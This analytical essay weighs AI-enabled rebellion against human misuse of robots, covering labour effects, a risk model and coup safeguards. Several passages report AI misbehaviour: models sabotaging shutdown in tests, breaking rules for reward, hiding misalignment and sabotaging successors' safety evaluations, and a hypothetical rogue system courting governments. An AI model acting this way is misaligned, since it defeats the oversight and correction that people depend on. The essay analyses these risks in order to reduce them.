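*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, compares relying on AI that can replace workers to living off oil. Companies and governments invest in ordinary people because people bring in profits and taxes, or because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. An oil state gets its money from oil, so it gains less by educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on every government that relies on it. Companies would first stop hiring and then lay people off. Governments would lose income tax and gain tax from AI companies. Schools and welfare would no longer pay for themselves, and people without money would find it hard to demand them.

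Unlike most of the argument about robots, the comparison with oil can draw on historical evidence. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. It now gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund.

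Dictatorships with oil also differ greatly in how their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, the rate fell from 263 to 109.

The argument's main weakness is that governments with the same source of income can treat their people very differently. Research that Drago and Laine discuss suggests that Oman's rulers built a welfare state partly because they feared a revolt. A ruler with a robot army would have less reason to fear one, so the more useful model is Norway, which had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine also think the resource curse would be worse with AI than with oil, because oil runs out and oil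 states still need people to work in government and the army.

In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, companies paid only 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Most of these governments therefore still have a strong financial reason to want their people in work. If the companies' share rose towards the share that oil provides in an oil state, it would be an early sign that Drago and Laine were right.

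### What factory robots did to jobs and wages

The best-known evidence on robots and employment comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). It studied industrial robots, which do tasks such as welding, painting and packaging without a human operator. It compared American commuting zones, 722 of them according to MIT Sloan, which are areas where most people both live and work.

The researchers could not simply compare places that bought many robots with places that bought few, since a struggling town might buy robots because it is struggling. They instead estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it had before the robots arrived. In simplified form,

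exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry),

where the sum runs over 19 industries. To avoid picking up purely American troubles, they used the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. For example, suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A zone where 20% of workers make cars has an exposure of 2, and a zone where 5% do has an exposure of 0.5.

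Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in an average commuting zone, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs by this estimate. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods and profits, so their national estimates are smaller: employment fell by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42%, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The national figures depend more on their model of how places trade with each other.

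The local result is more convincing because the most exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and because other kinds of machinery and computing did not have the same negative effects. Robots seem to have differed because they took over workers' tasks faster than cheaper production created new demand for workers.

Later studies found milder effects. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same kind of zones between 2005 and 2016 and found that robots reduced employment in the earlier years but increased it in the later ones, with a similar pattern in local wages. A summary from the University of Notre Dame attributes this reversal mainly to the car industry, so it may not apply elsewhere. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that jobs in business services made up for those lost in factories. *Robots and the Public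 Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that French and Spanish firms grew after adopting robots, but at their competitors' expense. Job growth at a company that adopts robots may therefore not mean more jobs in its town.

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found that robots had a minimal effect on employment overall. The exceptions included the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs. *Robots and wages*, a separate analysis of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, found an average effect on wages close to zero.

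These studies are good evidence against the idea that robots always destroy jobs on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about robots that could do most of what people do, because each machine studied had a narrow set of tasks and displaced workers could move to other work. The studies also measured jobs and pay, and workers can keep both while losing the ability to win a strike.

Future robots could take some of the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, scored 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what robotics aims to do. Pile-driver operators scored highest and university language teachers lowest. Exposure was highest in badly paid physical work, whereas language models mostly affect office work, which often pays more. An accountant displaced by software could retrain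 as a lorry driver, but lorry drivers ranked seventh for exposure to robots. Sartor and colleagues call their results an upper bound because the scores don't account for cost, safety rules or whether today's robots can do the work at all.

### Forecasts and the figures so far

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. It also reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to replace most professional work within a year to 18 months.

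Nothing like that is visible in American unemployment, which was 4.0% in November 2026, but the rate is less reassuring than it looks. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall of a tenth of a point to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force, and reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. However, spending on AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

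Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but it did find hints that employers in those occupations had slowed their hiring of young people. If Drago and Laine are right, hiring of young people would probably weaken first, but the slowdown could also have other causes. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

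The labour share, the part of output paid to workers, looks more worrying. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, then fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop happened before companies could buy capable AI. Trade, weaker unions and older kinds of automation may all have contributed. Workers' share can therefore fall a long way in a rich democracy, but these figures do not show that AI caused the fall. A drop to 20%, as in the invented economy, would be several times larger than any so far.

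### How the gains could spread

Many economists expect robots to make most people richer, as earlier machines did, partly because technology creates new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites research by Autor and colleagues showing that most people in the United States now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of work will keep employing people only if people are better or cheaper than robots at enough of the new tasks. Past machines left such tasks because each could do only a few things. If robots can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, creating more jobs will not help workers much.

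Robots should also make many goods cheaper. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 and rent takes $20,000 of it. The money left for everything else falls from $40,000 to $20,000, so the worker is no worse off if robots halve the price of everything except housing. But if rent rises to $25,000, the remaining $15,000 buys only three-quarters of what the worker could afford before. Cheaper goods protect people only if land, energy and other things that robots cannot easily make more of stay affordable. Companies must also compete, or they can keep prices high and take the savings as profit.

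Wide shareholding could help workers even if wages never recover. Freeman favours employee ownership, under which workers receive part of their pay in shares or profits. In the invented economy, where workers earn 40 and owners 160, workers who owned an eighth of the companies would receive another 20, bringing their income back to 60. They would have to own half of the companies to regain their original 60% share of total income.

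An average of an eighth seems achievable, but it doesn't show how the shares are distributed. If senior staff own most of them, a cleaner with no shares still loses a third of their pay. People also need to acquire shares while they still have wages to save or the bargaining power to demand them. People in countries that neither make nor own robots would need some other claim on the profits.

Barr set out similar conditions in the speech at Yale. According to IANS's *US* (2026), he said that how widely the benefits spread would depend partly on competition, workers' bargaining power and whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive. He added that competition between AI companies had kept access fairly broad so far. If a few firms pull ahead, small businesses may struggle to get comparable technology, and more of the returns will go to those firms' owners.

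### When inequality becomes a catastrophe

An economy in which workers get 70 and owners get 130 is more unequal than one in which workers get 60 and owners get 40. Many people would call the first economy unfair, but it would be odd to call it a catastrophe if nobody was destitute and voters could still change how the gains were divided.

Mass poverty would be a catastrophe even in a booming economy. If robots cut workers' total income from 60 to 40 and put half of them out of work, those still employed could each earn a third more than before while the unemployed had nothing. People could die for lack of food or medicine before a government acted. A country that kept its elections could still repair the damage for the survivors, as countries have after depressions.

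Permanent loss of influence is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer decide what the economy was for. Some people might accept a future like Hibbard's "bread and circuses", but their comfort would depend on the owners' goodwill. If the owners' grandchildren stopped the payments, people with no economic or political leverage could not make them resume. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under extreme economic concentration as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very severe. Carvalho also considers it possible that AI will bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

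One test that separates these futures is whether a government that halved everybody's payments would lose the next election and leave office. If so, people still have real influence, however rich the owners are. Otherwise, they have already lost it, even if the payments are generous and nobody has yet tried to cut them.

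## Which risk is greater, and whether reducing one raises the other

A coup, a robot rebellion or an economy that no longer needs workers would do the most harm if people could never undo it. In the near future, harm caused by the people who control robots is more likely than a rebellion because it doesn't require robots to be as capable. A rebellion by far more capable robots could be worse, since it might leave nobody alive to recover. Reducing the risk of rebellion can also increase the risk of misuse, because a robot that reliably obeys is less likely to rebel but more useful to a dictator.

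### Likelihood, warning signs and neglect

Harm directed by people has a long history. Coup plotters have succeeded without robots, and Chinese police forces already buy AI after protests. The evidence for rebellion comes mostly from laboratory tests, such as those in which models interfered with their own shutdown, and from a few incidents elsewhere, none of which came close to a takeover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations of the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused some of its training, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

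An operator also starts with advantages that a rebel system would have to acquire. A president planning a coup has a treasury, a chain of command and some claim to people's obedience, and can pay human electricians to keep the robots charged. A dictatorship with robots is therefore much easier to imagine than a government run by robots, if the robots are only somewhat better than today's.

This reasoning is weaker for systems that surpass people at almost everything. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though such a system could still fail to take over. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all. Both the survey and the review predate the shutdown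 tests.

A misaligned system may give much less warning than some human operators would. Voters can read a law that puts the president's orders first, and a government would struggle to hide the purchase of a hundred thousand robot soldiers. By contrast, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when somebody is testing them. It also describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents sabotage the safety evaluations of the next system, and the developer unknowingly deploys a misaligned successor. That successor would be more capable, and could sabotage the evaluations of the system after it.

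But a secret loyalty can be as hard to detect as a training fault, and an open warning helps only if somebody has the power to act on it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that apparent success at alignment could make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led them to trust that deterrence will always work.

In 2025, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, rated AI-enabled coups as about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected. Researchers have since started work on secret loyalties, so the gap in attention may have narrowed. Both problems receive only a small share of AI research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that safety research of every kind accounts for no more than about 2% of AI publications.

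Davidson adds that the case for working to prevent coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. To do the same amount of good, a researcher who switched from alignment to coup prevention would then have to lower the chance of a coup ten times as much as they would have lowered the chance of an AI takeover. That is possible in a field with very few people, provided progress is reasonably easy.

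### Would a person or a machine be the worse ruler?

In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson compares how bad the two kinds of takeover would be. Davidson argues that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people because developers reward them for behaving well, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. But the people and AI systems that would seize power are probably worse than average.

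This selection could reverse the comparison, because the values of future AI systems are harder to predict than those of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems and people are scored on how good their values are. The AI systems' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 12, averaging 6, and the people's from 3 to 7, averaging 5. If only those scoring below 3.5 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average 1.75 and the people 3.25. The AI systems that seized power would then have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems have better values on average.

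Davidson doubts that the cut-off works so neatly, because whether somebody seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their ultimate aims are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but its goals might still be fairly decent. People who seize power are especially likely to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and they can be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in a machine. But Davidson also expects future systems to be trained more on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, so they might use the future for something with little value to people. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is a reason to take this worry seriously. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

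Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, disagreed about *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, while many goals an AI might have leave no place for people. Another replied that past conquerors had practical reasons to keep people alive, and that a dictator as brutal as Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95% of humanity. In response, a commenter said that survivors could still hope for something better, whereas extinction would end that hope.

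The point about extinction is strong, but its weight depends on the survivors' chances of ending a dictatorship. Some past dictatorships fell because soldiers changed sides, or because the ruler died and the heirs quarrelled. Loyal robot soldiers would not change sides, and robots with fixed goals could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes human extinction from a collapse that civilisation can never reverse, and both from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It argues that concentration of power alone does not establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the concentrated power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

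This is a fair objection to arguments that go straight from "one company owns most of the robots" to "humanity has lost its future". The same standard applies to rebellion. Robots could wreck the world economy without destroying civilisation, and could destroy civilisation without killing everyone, since people are widely dispersed and some depend little on modern infrastructure. But governments can't wait for proof that the harm is permanent, because by then it would be too late to act.

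### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that developers seem to face a catastrophe whether alignment fails or succeeds. A misaligned system may take control from humanity, while the people who control an aligned one may use it to dominate everyone else. Their argument is about future systems that surpass humans at virtually every mental task, and they think it is especially pressing for robots.

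Reducing the risk of rebellion can increase the risk of deliberate misuse, because misuse requires a system that does what its user wants. The owner of the imaginary reservoir could not hold the city to ransom if the guards ignored orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this tradeoff depends on context and that developers can sometimes avoid it. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover but too loosely to carry out a dictator's plans. A system might also serve a very broad group, or have goals too limited to require much power. However, a powerful, partially aligned system might follow orders just well enough for somebody to commit one catastrophic act, while remaining nearly as likely as before to take over.

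Whether more alignment raises the risk of misuse depends on which techniques developers use, who else can use them, and what stops those people from doing harm.

### Safety techniques that a dictator could use

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some of the most influential techniques developers use to make AI systems behave as intended plausibly make misuse easier.

| Technique | Intended use | How it could help misuse |
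|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI model rate a system's answers, and training makes well-rated behaviour more common | Makes the system more useful to a malicious user, and lets designers reward behaviour that serves only them |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter patterns inside the network to make the system more honest, for example, or less prone to seek power | Lets engineers push the same traits the other way |
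| Corrigibility | The system accepts correction from outside | The system also accepts new goals from somebody with bad intentions |
| Robustness | The system keeps behaving the same way in unfamiliar or hostile situations | Little direct help, though it can preserve goals that were bad from the start |

Learning from feedback usually includes training a system to refuse harmful requests, which works against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous in the first place. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022), which introduced a method in which a language model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledged this problem, stating that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

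A technique's danger also depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it into ignoring its training. Retraining it with new feedback requires at least an online service that allows retraining, and altering its internal patterns requires access to the network itself. For now only the designers have that access, unless somebody steals the model or its owner publishes it. The people best placed to misuse these techniques are therefore the designers and anyone who can give them orders, such as a chief executive or a government.

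Corrigibility conflicts most directly with protection against misuse. Guards that turn engineers away could be made to accept changes to their software, but they would then also accept changes from engineers sent by a corrupt director. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore suggest studying whether a tendency to preserve goals could make misuse harder without making a takeover much more likely.

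Giving a system less freedom to act on its own also reduces one risk while raising the other. A system that did nothing without instructions would be less likely to rebel, but it would have no reason of its own to refuse harmful ones. A very capable system that pursued its own goals would probably succeed in resisting misuse if that were one of them.

Other safety work avoids much of the conflict. Robustness research could make robots harder to trick without giving anyone new ways to change their goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety" to find ways to prevent takeovers without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's behaviour. A switch that cuts a robot's power, for example, would make rebellious guards less dangerous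 without making obedient ones more useful to an owner planning to demand a ransom.

They examine only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative. They think it gives developers a reason to choose techniques carefully, but not to give up on alignment. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods could be used for censorship, also opposes halting alignment research. It argues that poorly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides, and that misalignment will do more damage as AI systems act with less human oversight.

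### A model with three numbers

A simple model shows when better alignment reduces the total danger. Let m be the chance that advanced robots are misaligned, a the chance of a catastrophe if they are, and b the chance of a catastrophe if they are instead aligned to a few people. Then

risk from rebellion = m × a

operator-driven risk = (1 − m) × b.

The risks are equal when ma = (1 − m)b, that is, when m = b/(a + b). If, for illustration, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the risks are equal when m is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Rebellion is the greater risk if m is higher, and operators are the greater risk if it is lower.

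| Chance of misalignment (m) | Risk from rebellion | Operator-driven risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Cutting m from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the operator-driven risk from 0.06 to 0.09, so people who warn that alignment helps dictators are right about that. But the total still falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Rewriting the total as

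b + m(a − b)

shows why. When a is larger than b, lowering m always lowers the total, even after operators have become the greater risk. "Misuse is now the bigger danger" therefore does not imply "stop working on alignment".

It may still mean that the next researcher should work on misuse. When m is 0.1, eliminating misalignment would lower the total of 0.12 by 0.02, while halving b would lower it by 0.045. When m is 0.4, cutting m to 0.1 would lower the total by 0.06, while halving b would lower it by only 0.03.

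The result reverses if b is larger than a. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, cutting m from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the total from 0.22 to 0.28, because it replaces robots that might cause a catastrophe with robots that are more likely to help somebody cause one. Even so, keeping robots misaligned would be a poor defence against dictators. Cutting m to 0.1 and also halving b lowers the total from 0.22 to 0.145.

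Whether rebellion or misuse by the people in control is the greater risk probably depends on how capable the robots are. Robots that cannot run a power station are unlikely to overthrow humanity, but they might help a president seize power from a parliament, so the risk of misuse could well be greater. With systems that surpass people at everything, the risk of rebellion could be much higher. An alignment technique that makes rebellion less likely but misuse easier might therefore raise the total risk while robots are limited and lower it once they are more capable.

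The model also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a rebellion would be k times as bad as an operator-driven catastrophe, better alignment reduces expected harm whenever k × a is greater than b. If rebellion would be ten times as bad, for example, better alignment reduces expected harm unless b is at least ten times a. If human rule would be worse, as Davidson thinks it might be, k is below 1 and the case for better alignment is weaker.

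### Cases that mix the two risks

In the model, every aligned robot serves a few people, but some might serve nearly everyone. If half of the aligned cases were inclusive in this way and carried no risk of misuse, the operator-driven risk would halve, just as if b had halved. Inclusive robots would need to understand what very different people want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that proposals to make AI systems more socially judicious can also make them more competent, and people worried about takeover may object for that reason. In the model, such proposals could lower b while raising a.

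A coup in which the robots only pretend to be loyal to the leader belongs to both scenarios. It counts as rebellion in the model because the robots are misaligned, but they control the capital because of the leader's ambition. Preventing coups would therefore lower a as well as b. A system could also seek out such a leader. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a rogue system might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Governments with little to lose might accept.

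Concentrated control also makes a rebellion more dangerous. If every robot in an army accepts orders signed with one digital key, an AI system that steals the key can command the whole army. Dividing control makes it more likely that some part of the army rebels, but much less likely that all of it does. Suppose a single AI system directs the army and has a 5% chance of rebelling. If five systems each directed a fifth of the army instead, each with an independent 5% chance of rebelling, the chance of at least one rebelling would be about 23%, but the chance of all five rebelling would be about one in three million. The advantage shrinks if the five systems share the same training.

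Competition for power can also make misalignment more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. If the race doubled m from 0.1 to 0.2 in the original example, the total risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.14, even if neither government planned to misuse its robots.

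Measures that slow such a race could therefore reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that social measures seldom reduce one risk while raising the other. They consider publishing powerful models a possible exception, because it stops a few companies from having the only copies but lets anyone remove the safeguards. They also expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, since laws and institutions could do little to stop a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it was outside human control.

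*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more drastic measure. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent misalignment, but according to the paper it would also reduce other dangers, including concentrated power. Enforcing it would mean tracking down AI chips, which would give governments new powers. The paper's response to this concern is that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because aligned superintelligence could give enormous power to whoever developed it.

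### Why experts rank the risks differently

Hibbard, and Harari in 2018, considered human misuse the greater risk. Their case is strongest for the near future, when robots will still depend on people. It is much weaker if it assumes that AI systems are tools with no goals of their own, since models in shutdown tests have sabotaged the off switch to finish a task.

Others consider loss of control the greater risk. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". If the comparison is apt, what human operators want will matter little once they have built such a system. But the comparison doesn't apply to the years before that, when operators could still do lasting harm.

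A third position treats both as leading dangers. Davidson holds it, and so does Anthropic in the text that guides its model Claude. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces this text, which lists a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AI systems with goals contrary to humanity's or by a group of people who use AI to seize power illegitimately. The text expressly includes Anthropic and its employees in the second group. This position fits the evidence best, because the two risks share several causes and neither is remote enough to ignore, but it is no guide to how to divide a budget between them.

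*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find out where people's arguments about AI risk diverge. It used almost every episode released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI risk and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and made the final choice. The models found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. They classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

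The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers. They judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) had conclusions that one person could not consistently hold. Within those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns below would match.

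| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions, but the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI can be kept under control. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each stage and use good systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control over systems that modify themselves, and that there would be no second chance after an existential mistake. New evidence could in principle narrow this dispute more easily than one about whether extinction matters.

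The study also grouped the causal arguments that guests used. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Eight argued that AI systems are tools and that the danger is human misuse, and seven warned that concentrated AI power could enable authoritarian control. These counts don't show which risk the speakers considered greater. The models classed the eight who blamed misuse as optimists about existential risk, because they denied a threat from AI itself, and the seven who feared authoritarian control as pessimists. People who worry about what operators will do are therefore counted among both the optimists and the pessimists.

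Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted for thirty speakers and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with AI-written summaries, so they could have missed errors in the summaries, and they did not check how the models later sorted the disagreements. The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, which the researchers allowed for when calculating the uncertainty. One interviewer chose the guests, and not all of them were AI experts. Koçak and colleagues describe what the guests argued without judging who was right.

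## Rules on who may command robots and what robots must refuse

Governments can decide who may give orders to robots without first settling whether rebellion or misuse is the greater risk. The owner of the imaginary reservoir could hold a city to ransom because the guards took orders from one person, carried out whatever that person ordered, and told nobody else. Rules could change any of these conditions, but the people in charge of enforcing the rules may have the strongest reason to break them.

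Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes many safeguards, including five that directly concern robots. Each blocks a different step towards a coup but depends on people whom a determined leader could try to replace or get around.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who enforces it | How a leader could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots refuse unlawful orders | Using robots for crimes that human staff might refuse to commit | Developers, through training, and whoever tests the robots | Have the robots retrained, buy different ones, or change the law |
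| Published rules of behaviour | Robots openly built to put one person first | Legislators, voters, customers and journalists | Classify the rules, or publish one set and train on another |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Robots with a hidden master entering the army | Independent auditors | Deny them access or choose friendly ones |
| Several independent suppliers | One compromised company controlling every robot | Officials who buy robots and legislators who fund them | Merge the suppliers or ban the awkward ones |
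| A limit on how many robots one person directs | One commander having enough force for a coup | Other commanders, courts, and software that checks who signed an order | Put loyal people in the other posts or declare an emergency |

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects them to reduce the risk anyway. Some people would seize power if the chance arose but would not spend a year dismantling rules to create one. Removing a safeguard can also require the consent of people who would lose from its removal. Safeguards that impose little burden are harder to remove because a leader has less of an excuse. For example, a president can complain that a two-year audit leaves the army without robots, but can't say the same of a two-day audit. These safeguards would not stop a leader who has already decided on a coup and has time to prepare it.

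### How many people should have to agree?

Forethought suggests that orders to military robots should pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. Requiring more approvals makes an illegal order less likely to go through, but also makes it harder to respond to a real attack.

Suppose five officials each hold a digital key. Each has a 30% chance of approving a particular illegal order and a 90% chance of being reached in time to approve an urgent lawful one. If the officials act independently, these invented numbers give the following results.

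| Approvals needed | Illegal order goes through | Urgent lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four approvals looks like a reasonable compromise, but how well it works depends on who appoints the keyholders. If the president can dismiss them and appoint loyalists who would each approve the illegal order with a probability of 90%, it will go through 92% of the time. The limit would be harder to defeat if the legislature and the courts chose some of the keyholders. It would also give less protection than the table suggests if keyholders watched one another for signs of who will win, like the 20 commanders in the earlier example.

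A limit on military robots could also fail to cover civilian ones. Forethought argues that oversight of a factory should depend on what it could produce. A plant that makes delivery drones needs close supervision if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch it to making weapons.

### Looking for a hidden master

Dividing command among five officials does not help if the robots secretly obey somebody else. To detect such hidden loyalty, Forethought wants auditors to examine the AI model's internals and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, its change history and the logs of who did what, since tampering may leave traces there that do not appear in the robot's behaviour. Outsiders should do this work, but if a company refuses to show them everything, its own staff could audit with full access while the outsiders see less.

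Forethought also recommends making tampering harder. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code computed from its contents, and store it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored one. This check would not detect a secret loyalty added during training, because the model would already contain it when the fingerprint was taken.

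These precautions have to work even against chief executives, because Forethought considers senior insiders the greatest threat. That is difficult for security staff, whom the chief executive can dismiss. This is one reason to buy from several companies, whose systems can then monitor one another. If one supplier is far ahead of the rest, the only systems good enough to audit the robots might have the same secret loyalty. But buying from three suppliers offers less protection than it seems to if all three build on the same underlying model.

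### Robots that put the law before their owner

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should build AI agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as requiring an agent to reject illegal actions even when they would serve the person it works for. The argument comes from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. A lorry driver who dumps poison in a river on an employer's orders is still responsible for doing it. Agency law assumes that such people have their own duty to obey the law, which helps stop employers from profiting at outsiders' expense.

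A law-following robot guard at the reservoir would admit police officers with a court order, even if the owner objected. It would also refuse to assault or rob anyone. These cases are fairly easy, and they account for a large part of the harm that private owners could do with robots.

The proposal is weaker where the law was written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules that prevent human traders from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. A plotter could exploit this by dividing a coup into innocent-looking jobs, with one robot closing a road, another escorting a convoy and a third switching off a telephone mast. Forethought notes that some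 misuse becomes visible only over many requests, and recommends that people review logs of requests as well as relying on refusals.

#### An order that may or may not be legal

Suppose a president declares an emergency after a close election and orders robots to keep members of parliament out of their building, supposedly for their safety. The attorney general calls the order lawful, but a lower court disagrees and an appeal is pending, so a robot told to follow the law has no agreed answer on whether the order is lawful.

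It could still compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the order is lawful, H the harm of obeying it if it is unlawful, and D the harm of refusing it if it is lawful. Refusing does less expected harm when

(1 − q) × H > q × D, that is, when q < H / (H + D).

If illegally closing a parliament would be 99 times as harmful as wrongly leaving it open, the robot should refuse unless it is at least 99% sure that the order is lawful. For an order to close a street, where the two mistakes might be equally harmful, 50% would be enough.

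Developers could require a court's confirmation for a few listed actions, such as detaining legislators or stopping a vote count, rather than trust each robot with this calculation. If the court can rule within hours, waiting does little harm. Plotters would therefore insist that there was no time to ask, and an enemy who wanted to paralyse the army could try to make lawful orders look doubtful.

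#### A ruler who changes the law

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. The authorities had kept the communist deputies out, and stormtroopers stood inside the hall during the vote. But the decrees that followed had the form of law, so a robot trained to obey current law would probably have enforced them.

Developers could instead make robots follow the law as it stood on a certain date, which would have the advantages and drawbacks of static alignment. Robots that followed the German law of 1932 would have refused many of Hitler's orders. But American robots that followed the law of 1850 would have kept returning escaped slaves to their owners after Congress repealed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1864. Even before the repeal, they would have enforced a law that many people refused to obey.

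A compromise would let robots follow most new laws at once but delay any that affected elections, the courts or control of the robots themselves. Robots might act on those laws only after two branches of government had approved them and a year had passed. These requirements would slow down a new president who had just won a majority, but they would not stop a ruler who controlled every branch and could wait a year.

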